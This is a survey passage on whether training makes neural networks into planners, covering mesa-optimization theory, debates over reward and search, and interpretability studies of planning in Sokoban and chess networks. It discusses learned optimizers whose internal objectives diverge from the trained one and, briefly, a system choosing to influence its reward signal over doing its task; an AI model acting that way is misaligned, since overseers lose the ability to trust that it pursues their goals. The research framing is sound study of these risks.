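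## The argument that training favours planners, and the objection to it, 2016 to 2026

Designers decided in advance whether the agents in these benchmarks would plan, so the results reveal little about a network that starts with neither a model nor a search procedure. Some writers on AI safety expect such a network to become a planner anyway if its training tasks are hard enough. Their argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

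1. Training keeps whatever internal mechanism scores best on its objective and data.
2. On varied and difficult tasks, a mechanism that predicts the consequences of actions and compares them scores better than any set of stored responses that fits in the same network.
3. The network can run such a mechanism, and training can reach it through small changes that each raise the score.
4. Therefore, enough training on such tasks produces a network that models its environment and plans.

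The opening premise only describes training pressure. The dispute is over whether planning scores better within a network of fixed size, and whether small changes can lead to planning.

A similar argument is that companies will build planning agents because such agents are more useful. This version does not depend on a claim about small changes, since a programmer can write a search procedure directly.

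### Why developers might prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern, makes an argument of this kind. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed building advanced AI systems as tools that give advice and leave decisions to people. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

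Gwern's economic argument is that people slow machines down and make mistakes. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. In "advanced chess", players consult programs during the game. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

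He also argues that systems able to act will learn better, because they can choose which examples to study, which part of an image to examine and when to stop computing. Similarly, a statistical trial that adapts to its results as they arrive can often stop after collecting a fraction of the usual sample. Finally, an agent can always match a tool by only communicating, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even then, the comparison is between the best possible systems, which developers may not find.

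These arguments favour systems that act over systems that advise, but they don't favour planners over reactive policies. Karnofsky's map program is already a planner, because it compares the predicted results of different routes. One of Gwern's examples of an agent is YouTube's recommender, which switched from predicting the next video to REINFORCE, a model-free policy-gradient method. The commercial case for planning has to rest on results like those from chess, where the strongest engines still search. Results from simulated robots are evidence against that case, because the model-free SimbaV2 did better than the model-based TD-MPC2.

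*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates both versions. It says that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want that, and that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends it. The second claim is about the optimiser, so evidence of customer demand cannot establish it.

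### Learned optimizers

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a general pattern in which a slow outer process shapes a fast inner one. Natural selection and bankruptcy learn inefficiently, but they respond to actual outcomes. The brains and firms they shape learn much faster but can be badly mistaken. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when neural network training would have this structure in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

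"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system's behaviour alone doesn't make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, because the person who designed it had already done the searching.

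Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. The network's internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may instead learn to reach red things, and the difference will appear only when it meets a blue door.

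A network that simulates action sequences and picks the one that scores highest on its internal objective would be both a decision-time planner and a learned optimizer. But a learned optimizer need not be a planner, since it might search for the best arrangement of words or numbers without predicting how any action would affect an environment. A network may also have an excellent implicit world model and never use it to search.

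Hubinger and colleagues reasoned from theory, not experiments, and expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought some conditions would make learned search more likely and others would make it less likely.

| Condition | Learned search becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | more likely | search can find an answer for each new case |
| Pressure for short descriptions | more likely | one search procedure can replace many stored responses |
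| Memory between steps | more likely | the network has longer to finish a calculation |
| Larger networks | more likely | they can represent more kinds of algorithm |
| People in the environment | more likely | a network that predicts people's choices could reuse that machinery to make its own |
| Simple or narrow tasks | less likely | a few rules are enough, as in tic-tac-toe |
| A penalty on computing time | less likely | training can work out good responses in advance |
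| Search built in by the designers | less likely | there is less left for learned search to do |
| Training by small steps | less likely | half a search procedure may score no better than none |

They add that stored heuristics have the advantage whenever developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it. Chess, Go and shogi seemed to them to be exceptions. They wrote that if a plain Q-learning network could ever play chess well, it would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network that plays strong chess in a single pass, though it learned by imitating a chess engine that searches, not by Q-learning. Researchers can find out whether such networks search only by examining them.

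### Search in varied environments

The case for search in varied environments has a simple mathematical form. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose the environment consists of N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, and it costs f(x) of them to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

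(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training does best with the x that makes this largest. One more bit of search is therefore worth building as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training.

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². The largest search that training can support is then 10 bits.

| Number of situations, N | Best amount of search, x | Total bits per situation | Total without any search |
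|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With one situation, search is almost worthless. With 1,000, it supplies everything.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that no two situations share a policy. If 1,000 situations fall into 20 families, and a single policy works throughout each family, the row for N = 20 applies, where learned search adds half a bit to 50. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague for this reason, and they call the formula a toy model. A video game with a thousand levels, for example, may contain a thousand different problems or only a handful. The formula implies that variety favours search only where the situations have few regularities in common.

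### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that optimisers tend to find simple solutions, and that a search procedure can be a very short description of a complicated policy.

Counting table entries shows how this could work. In a deterministic world with 1,000 states and four actions, a complete model lists the next state for every pair of state and action, which takes 4,000 entries. A policy for reaching one goal lists an action for every state, which takes 1,000 entries. If every state is a possible goal, policies for all 1,000 goals take 1,000,000 entries. The model takes fewer entries than the policies whenever there are more goals than actions (here, more than four), however many states there are.

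Counting entries slightly understates the model's size relative to a policy's. Each entry in the model specifies one of 1,000 states, which takes about 10 bits, while each entry in a policy specifies one of four actions, which takes only 2.

| What the agent stores | Entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Policy for one goal | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Policy for 4 goals | 4,000 | 8,000 |
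| Policy for 20 goals | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Policy for every goal | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Measured in bits, the model is smaller only when there are more than 20 goals, but it is still 50 times smaller for an agent that may have to reach any state.

The count leaves out the search procedure, which the agent needs to choose actions using the model. A simple procedure checks every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on until it finds the goal. The program is short and doesn't grow with the world, so it adds little to the total storage.

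Running the search is a greater drawback. The policy needs one lookup per move, while the search may have to check all 4,000 transitions and record the states it has already seen. Its rounds also have to happen in order, because each starts from the states that the last one reached. If the goal is 30 moves away, a 20-layer network that completes one round per layer runs out of layers before the search reaches the goal. A recurrent network can run more rounds, because it can carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

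The count also treats the network as a table, although a network can compress both a policy and a model. Suppose the 1,000 states are the squares of an empty grid, 25 by 40, and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. The million-entry policy then reduces to the rule of going north if the goal is further north, and likewise for the other directions. The model reduces to a rule of about the same length, so it no longer has an advantage in size, and it still needs a search. If the grid is then filled with randomly placed walls, the simple policy leads into dead ends. The model only has to add a list of walls, while a policy for every goal has to encode many detours.

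A better version of the argument avoids tables. The model and the search procedure can together generate the whole policy for every goal, so the shortest description of that policy cannot be longer than the model and search procedure combined. This is true in any world, but it supports the case for planners only if training favours short descriptions.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that training does not favour networks that search internally. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a result, regardless of how long the program takes to run. By that standard, one of the best ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time is expensive. In Vendrov's illustration, training instead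 looks for the program that gives the best approximate answer using at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Any computation the network uses for search can't be used for a better reactive policy.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They think a penalty on computing time would work against learned search, and they note that evolution had to compress the plan of the brain into DNA, whereas training sets each weight directly. Vendrov accepts that search may win in randomised mazes and other environments with few regularities to exploit.

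One commenter replied to Vendrov that simple behaviour corresponds to a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training from a random start is more likely to arrive at it. Vendrov answered that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is not the same as having a short description. His example was a network made of a single square matrix. Almost every random matrix is invertible, and there is generally no way to describe what it does that is shorter than the matrix itself. Neither side offered measurements from a realistic network.

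John Wentworth, who had tried to repair the good regulator theorem, replied that heuristics can themselves be general-purpose, and that search is recursive, since solving a problem involves solving smaller ones. On this view, a network could learn an efficient search without listing thousands of candidate actions. Another participant suggested that networks would learn many heuristics and use them to guide a small amount of search. Vendrov didn't object, but he reserved the word "search" for procedures that evaluate many candidates. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as search. A method that divides a problem into parts and solves them directly may be general and powerful, but it is not decision-time planning as defined here unless it compares the predicted results of possible actions.

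### What reward reinforces

A different objection starts from how model-free training changes a network. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who also writes as TurnTrout, made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, the kind used to refine AlphaGo's policy network.

Turner objects that training can select agents for getting reward without producing agents that try to get it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, a robot that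 earns rewards for tidying may acquire a rule that makes it grab any rubbish near the centre of its view.

His conclusion is about what an agent aims at, not whether it plans, so it is consistent with a robot that carefully plans how to tidy a room without aiming at reward. But his reasoning suggests a strong objection to the claim that training favours planners. If a rule of thumb produces the rewarded action, training strengthens that rule, and the update does not require a model or a search.

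A small calculation shows how heuristics could shut planning out. Suppose an agent chooses between a right action that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. Its probability of being right is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u is a number the network computes. The rate at which the expected reward rises with u, and so the average strength of the training signal, is

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when the agent is guessing and 0.0099 when a heuristic is right 99% of the time. The heuristic has cut the pressure for further improvement by a factor of about 25. A planner that would have been right every time now has little to add.

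A defender of planning can use the same formula to reply. If the heuristic is right 99% of the time in familiar situations but only half the time in unusual ones, the signal in the unusual ones is still 0.25. Training pressure therefore concentrates where heuristics fail. If those failures keep changing, each additional rule of thumb corrects only a few of them, while a general method of looking ahead could correct many. The objection is therefore strongest where a short list of rules covers nearly every situation.

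People often put the objection more strongly, saying that reward reinforces whatever computation came before it. Turner made this claim in his original essay, but withdrew it in November 2022 as untrue in general for policy-gradient methods. The update makes the rewarded action more likely by changing every weight that could help do so, including weights in mechanisms that played little part in the choice. Training therefore gives an advantage to heuristics that already work, but it can also strengthen other mechanisms.

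A critic offered a counterexample in a forum discussion. A simple network without memory is trained to choose between two levers when only the left one gives a reward. If its weights are then frozen and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left forever. A recurrent network is trained with the same model-free method, but the reward switches levers from time to time and the network receives its reward history as input. Even with its weights frozen, this network might fail about five times after a switch and then change levers. The critic argued that model-free training had here produced a model-based learner that pursues reward.

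The example shows that what training produces need not resemble the training procedure, but it is much weaker evidence of planning. The critic also points out that a simple rule about recent rewards could replace the recurrent network once the problem is solved. A network following such a rule would switch levers without predicting what either one will do. In the two-step task, too, an elaborate habit could reproduce a planner's choices.

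### Controllers that do not search

Even if training produces a system that pursues an outcome effectively, that system may not work by searching. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each and keep the best, as a training algorithm does with a network's weights. A control process gets only one attempt, as with a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and adjusts it according to what its sensors detect.

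Demski's examples form a rough progression. A thermostat corrects the temperature with one sensor and one switch. A plant pursues complicated ends in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented inside it. A guided missile may predict where its target is going but still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program uses search to control the game. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers the chess program but not the missile, even though the missile has a world model and homes in on a target. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this progression.

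If he is right, evidence that training produces effective, adaptable agents doesn't show that it produces planners, because it might be producing better controllers. Brooks's can-collecting robot is a modest example of a controller that works without planning. Demski also gives the main argument on the other side, that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But this is how engineers do it, and an optimiser might find other ways.

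Researchers have debated whether enough model-free training would lead to implicit search. In one forum exchange, a participant asked whether scaling up such training could eventually produce goal-directed agents in this way. The respondent answered "plausibly, but plausibly not". His intuition was that existing environments were simple enough for heuristics, so training would build those into the policy rather than turn the policy into a search. He thought this would change in sufficiently complex environments, but he didn't trust his intuition about how complex they would have to be.

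He also suggested that search might not help even in complicated environments, because it can pick out nonsensical actions that a learned model wrongly rates highly, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in its learned simulation of *Doom*. Asked how people avoid this, he speculated that they might have some sense of which predictions they can trust. A network would have to learn that too before search became useful.

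### Losing a model that is no longer needed

Training might also build a world model and later dismantle it. Gwern made this point in a discussion of networks that play the board game Othello. He imagined a version of the game with a button that wins it on the first move. A perfectly trained agent would learn to press the button and need to know nothing else about Othello. Chess endgame databases are a real example. They store the perfect move for every position they cover but contain no model of chess, although their makers needed the rules to compute them.

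So the pressure to know what actions lead to may last only while the agent still makes mistakes that such knowledge would correct. Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory of the brain similarly implies that practice at a stable task shifts control from planning to habit.

Turner objected that developers rarely train a large network until it stops improving, so conclusions about a perfectly trained agent may not hold for real ones. Gwern agreed that a large, broadly trained network would probably keep much of its world model, but he expected parts of that model to be lost when a large network is distilled into a small, specialised one to cut running costs. The two therefore disagree less than it first appears. The argument for planners is more plausible for a large network that keeps meeting new problems than for a small one that does a fixed job.

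### Planning is not the same as having a goal

Much of the interest in planners comes from concern about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Shimi asked in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether planning and being goal-directed are the same thing. Sutton and Barto had prompted the question by pairing planning with goal-directed behaviour, and stored values with habit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had drawn a similar contrast between two tic-tac-toe programs. They play identically, but only the one that works out its moves seems driven by a goal.

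Shah replied that planners are typically goal-directed, but that powerful model-free agents usually are too. He mentioned AlphaZero's network without its search, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. He also regards goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

Shah then offered a simpler case, an agent that escapes from mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. This works in any maze whose walls are all connected. The agent seems at least somewhat directed at getting out, yet it has no model of anything. Shimi agreed that an agent programmed with the rule, which was the kind Shah meant, would need no model, but assumed that an agent that had learned the rule would have inferred it from a model of mazes. That assumption may be wrong, since a policy-gradient learner could acquire the rule simply because following it kept earning rewards.

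Planning is not sufficient for having a goal either. A planner needs some standard for comparing predicted outcomes, but that standard can come from outside and change with every request. A route finder plans a route to the airport for one driver and to a supermarket for the next, and has no destination of its own. A world model without such a standard only predicts. Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes that an intelligent agent has a goal-model separate from its world model. The two are of the same general type, but the goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes the idea as not yet fully formed, and also suggests that the outermost loop of human decision-making may be a control process instead of a search.

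Observation alone may not show whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that fitting a goal to an agent's behaviour shows how well a formal model describes the agent, but not necessarily anything inside it. The paper also finds problems with definitions based on internal mechanisms, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a network coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

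In a later post, Turner still denies that reinforcement learning by itself will make agents value reward above all else, but he considers that outcome more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about it. He says he would be wrong if ordinary training produced a system that tried to influence the reward signal and that, when choosing between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time. Neither result would show whether the system plans.

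### Predictions that could separate the two sides

The argument for planners and the heuristics objection imply different results for several experiments on trained networks.

| Experiment | If training has produced a planner | If training has produced heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more computation before each action | Results improve, especially on problems that need long lookahead | Results change little |
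| Change the goal or block a route, without further training | The agent adjusts as soon as it has the information | The agent repeats its old response, unless a stored rule covers the change |
| Examine the network's internal activity | It contains information about later actions and their results | It mainly describes the present situation |
| Alter that activity | The agent follows the altered plan | Its actions do not change in a matching way |
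| Train similar networks on more varied tasks | Signs of planning increase | The heuristics multiply, and gaps remain between them |
| Penalise computing time during training | Signs of planning decrease | Little changes |

Several of these results would be ambiguous alone. Extra computation might help a network represent the current situation more accurately, without any lookahead. The network might also contain information about later actions without using it to choose them, since a good description of a position often makes the next few moves predictable. Altering the network's activity is more informative because it tests whether the supposed plan affects what the agent does.

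The choice of task matters as much as the method. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search in a puzzle with randomly generated layouts and irreversible mistakes, and Vendrov concedes that it may appear there. Finding a planner in such a puzzle would show that small training steps can reach one, which nobody had established in 2019, but it would not refute Vendrov's main claim. To do that, researchers would have to find search in a network trained on tasks full of regularities, where heuristics would have scored well with less computation. The argument for planners would be heavily undermined if a large recurrent network played the puzzle well without search.

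## Planning inside networks that run no search program, 2018 to 2026

Researchers first looked for planning in the behaviour of trained networks. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues gave the two-step task to a recurrent network they had trained by model-free reinforcement learning, and its choices followed the planner's pattern. But Akam, Costa and Dayan had shown that a habit can produce the same pattern if the player remembers where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. A recurrent network has such memory, so the result left open whether the network predicted where its choices would lead.

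### A model-free agent that behaves like a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, chose to recognise planning by its effects. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better when it has longer to think. They tested their agent, the DRC, on Sokoban and other games in which a program generates the levels, so that memorising moves would not be enough.

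The DRC's core is a stack of recurrent layers called ConvLSTMs. Each layer keeps a list of numbers in memory for every square of the grid, and updates each list with information from that square and its neighbours. The network runs the stack several times before every move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its memory from one move to the next. The version that worked best, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so information can pass through nine layers before the agent acts. The designers included no component that predicts the next state and no procedure for comparing moves.

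The training was model-free. Like AlphaGo's, it used policy gradient, but it made each action more or less likely depending on whether the estimated return was higher or lower than the network had predicted.

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on Sokoban levels that none of them had seen in training. Some of the other networks had a built-in planning structure.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
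|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates ahead with a model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), without a grid-shaped memory | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of possible futures | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | repeated value updates over a map | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning did worse than a plain convolutional network. A high score is also poor evidence of planning, because the residual network reached 96% with no recurrent layers. The DRC's advantage was how fast it learned. Recurrence alone doesn't explain its speed, since an LSTM with the same number of layers and ticks, but no separate memory for each square, learned slowly and solved only 74%.

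A built-in structure can help when it suits the task. In a simpler game, where the agent had to find a way through a grid of obstacles, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99% and VIN 97%.

The DRC also did better with extra time. Its solve rate improved by 4.7% when it received the first screen ten times before it had to move, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Heuristics that react to the current screen would not obviously benefit from receiving it again.

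The DRC also solved far more levels than MuZero in the experiments with Thinker. Part of that gap came from MuZero's world model, since MuZero did better when Chung and colleagues later gave it the kind of model that Thinker uses. A planner with a poor model can lose to good heuristics, so the DRC's success against MuZero does not show that the DRC plans.

Guez and colleagues knew that their tests did not identify the mechanism. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. But the argument that training favours planners depends on the mechanism, and even the benefit of extra time could come from representing the present board more accurately rather than from planning.

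### Reading plans from the agent's memory

Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. Their agent had three layers and three ticks, and was trained for 250 million steps on varied Sokoban levels.

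They guessed that an agent with a memory for each square would also store its plans square by square. For every square they defined two facts about the future:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. The true values become known only once the episode is over.

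To find out whether the agent's memory held these facts in advance, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. Each layer of this agent stores 32 numbers per square, which form a list g. The probe has 32 weights w for each of the five values k, computes

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the value with the highest score. With only 160 weights and a view of a single square, the probe is far too simple to solve a Sokoban level itself. If it predicts the future well, the agent must already have done the work.

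For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of the board. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so they scored the probes by macro F1, which gives all five values equal weight. The probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than those trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input barely improved the memory probes, but it helped the board probes considerably. So the agent keeps its information about a square's future at that square.

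When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some levels a direct but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. In others the agent changed which box it was going to push to which target.

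These examples, which the researchers selected, are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but a more systematic test supports them. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks, so the stored plan was coming closer to what the agent eventually did.

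To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers changed the plans. They added a probe's weights for some value k to the agent's memory of a square,

g′ = g + wₖ

which pushes the memory towards representing that value. They did this in specially designed levels that offered a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along it, wrote the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent itself had to walk further and 200 in which it had to push a box further. As a control, they repeated everything with weights from random probes.

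| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes diverted the agent in about 30% of cases in most of these tests, so some of the successes may come from disturbing the agent. Disturbance explains little of the effect in the third layer, where the margin is more than 70 percentage points for both kinds of level. It could explain more of the weakest result, for boxes in the first layer, where the margin is 25 points and the random results varied widely.

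The agent's plans also developed during training alongside its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a saved version's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps to think. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a similar agent that began to benefit from thinking time within 70 million steps. With further training, this benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve medium levels without the extra time.

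### How the agent builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how a DRC constructs its plans and found that they didn't need probes to do so. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for each square, called channels, which makes 96 channels in total. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave it in a particular direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the agent can store two plans for one square if two boxes have to cross it in different directions at different times.

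The researchers tested these labels by repeatedly erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel's value from the current screen. The agent depends on keeping its plans from one step to the next, since erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

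A route starts when the network detects a box, a target or the agent and raises the path channels on the squares beside it. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then lengthen the route. If the value for "right" is high on one square, one kernel might raise it on the next square to the right, while another kernel extends the route backwards from the target. If a box has to travel 12 squares along a corridor, building the route takes 12 rounds from one end but only six from both ends at once. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

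Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop a route from running through the obstacles. The same kernels can carry a negative value back along the route, erasing its last few squares so an alternative can grow from further back. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

The kernels encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative values encode that a box cannot enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. This implicit model is narrower than the explicit models in MuZero or Thinker, which predict the results of whole moves. The agent also evaluates routes more crudely than tree search does. It rejects routes that run into obstacles and favours those with stronger activations, but the researchers found no estimate of the total reward for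 each complete route.

Even so, the agent forms possible sequences of actions, discards some because of where they lead, and acts on what remains, which meets the definition of decision-time planning. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial and could not interpret 21 of the channels. But they found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four other networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

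They also used their account to change what the agent could do. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its routes faded on larger ones. Multiplying the route-extending kernels by 1.4 made longer routes stable and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. An agent that had only memorised responses to small boards would be unlikely to improve in this way.

The DRC provides an example that was missing in 2019. It shows that small weight changes, each based only on rewards, can produce a planner. It challenges critics such as Vendrov less, since Vendrov had allowed that search might work best in a puzzle like this. It is also unclear whether the DRC has the explicit internal objective that would make it a learned optimizer.

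### The agent that was supposed not to plan

Chung and colleagues classed the IMPALA agent as non-planning in their prediction study. IMPALA is named after its training algorithm, which the DRC also uses, so the two agents differed mainly in their networks. IMPALA's was a convolutional network with no memory between moves.

Chung and colleagues based the label on how such agents usually behave, including their poor results in tasks that seem to need planning, but did not look for plans inside IMPALA. Bush and colleagues have since reported evidence of planning in a residual network that was trained on Sokoban and, like IMPALA, has no recurrent layers. IMPALA might therefore have done some planning too, which would be one explanation for why access to its activations made its actions easier to predict.

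In a second test in the same study, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Access to the simulated futures of the explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, made this much easier, but access to the hidden activity of the DRC or IMPALA did not help. The researchers suggest that these two networks ignored the blue paint because it had no effect on reward.

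That result is a little surprising for the DRC, because Bush and colleagues could read from their agent's memory which squares it would step on. But Chung and colleagues trained their agent for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues, and its plans may still have been poor at that point. Their predictor also had to learn which parts of the memory were relevant, while Bush and colleagues trained a probe directly for each fact.

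Chung and colleagues best predicted what the DRC and IMPALA would do by training a separate world model, running the agent in it for five steps, and giving the result to the predictor. This worked better than using the explicit planners' own plans, as long as the world model was accurate. When the researchers made it inaccurate, for example by using a much smaller model, predictions of actions from the simulation generally worsened more than those from the explicit planners' plans. An observer with a good simulator can therefore predict what an agent will do without knowing whether it plans.

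### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, without search. The network they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores at each one.

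The DRC learned from its own rewards, whereas this version of Leela learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela. Look-ahead inside Leela would therefore show that distillation can transfer some of a planner's method as well as its answers, but it would be little evidence of whether rewards alone produce look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in chess puzzles where they thought it was most likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. Each had one best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The researchers concentrated on the third move.

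Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to a puzzle, such as removing a pawn, that altered the right answer without much affecting the weaker network's output. They ran Leela on the changed board and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original board, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell sharply, the original activations for that square must have held information important to choosing the move.

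They measured confidence in log odds,

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right move. In the middle of the network, the important square was often the one where the piece would land on the third move. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares that had no special role. Those averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

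They then looked for how this information reaches the decision. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Like every head, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting the single connection between those two squares lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

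Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This should hide what the rook could do from there, such as give checkmate. The block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

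Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same probe on a network with random weights reached 15%. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela had solved and that had a single best line, so it doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captured on the square where the player had just moved, compared with 47% of the original collection. All three kinds of evidence were weaker in the selected puzzles without such a capture. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Looking ahead along one line without comparing alternatives is not enough for decision-time planning.

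Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the landing square of one line's first move made the network more likely to choose the other line. Disrupting the landing square of a line's third move, still two turns away, often had the same effect. The network therefore seems to compare at least two possible lines of play.

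Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The probe's accuracy for the seventh was low, but higher than on a random network. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns of captures whether they came at the start of a line or later, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different depths.

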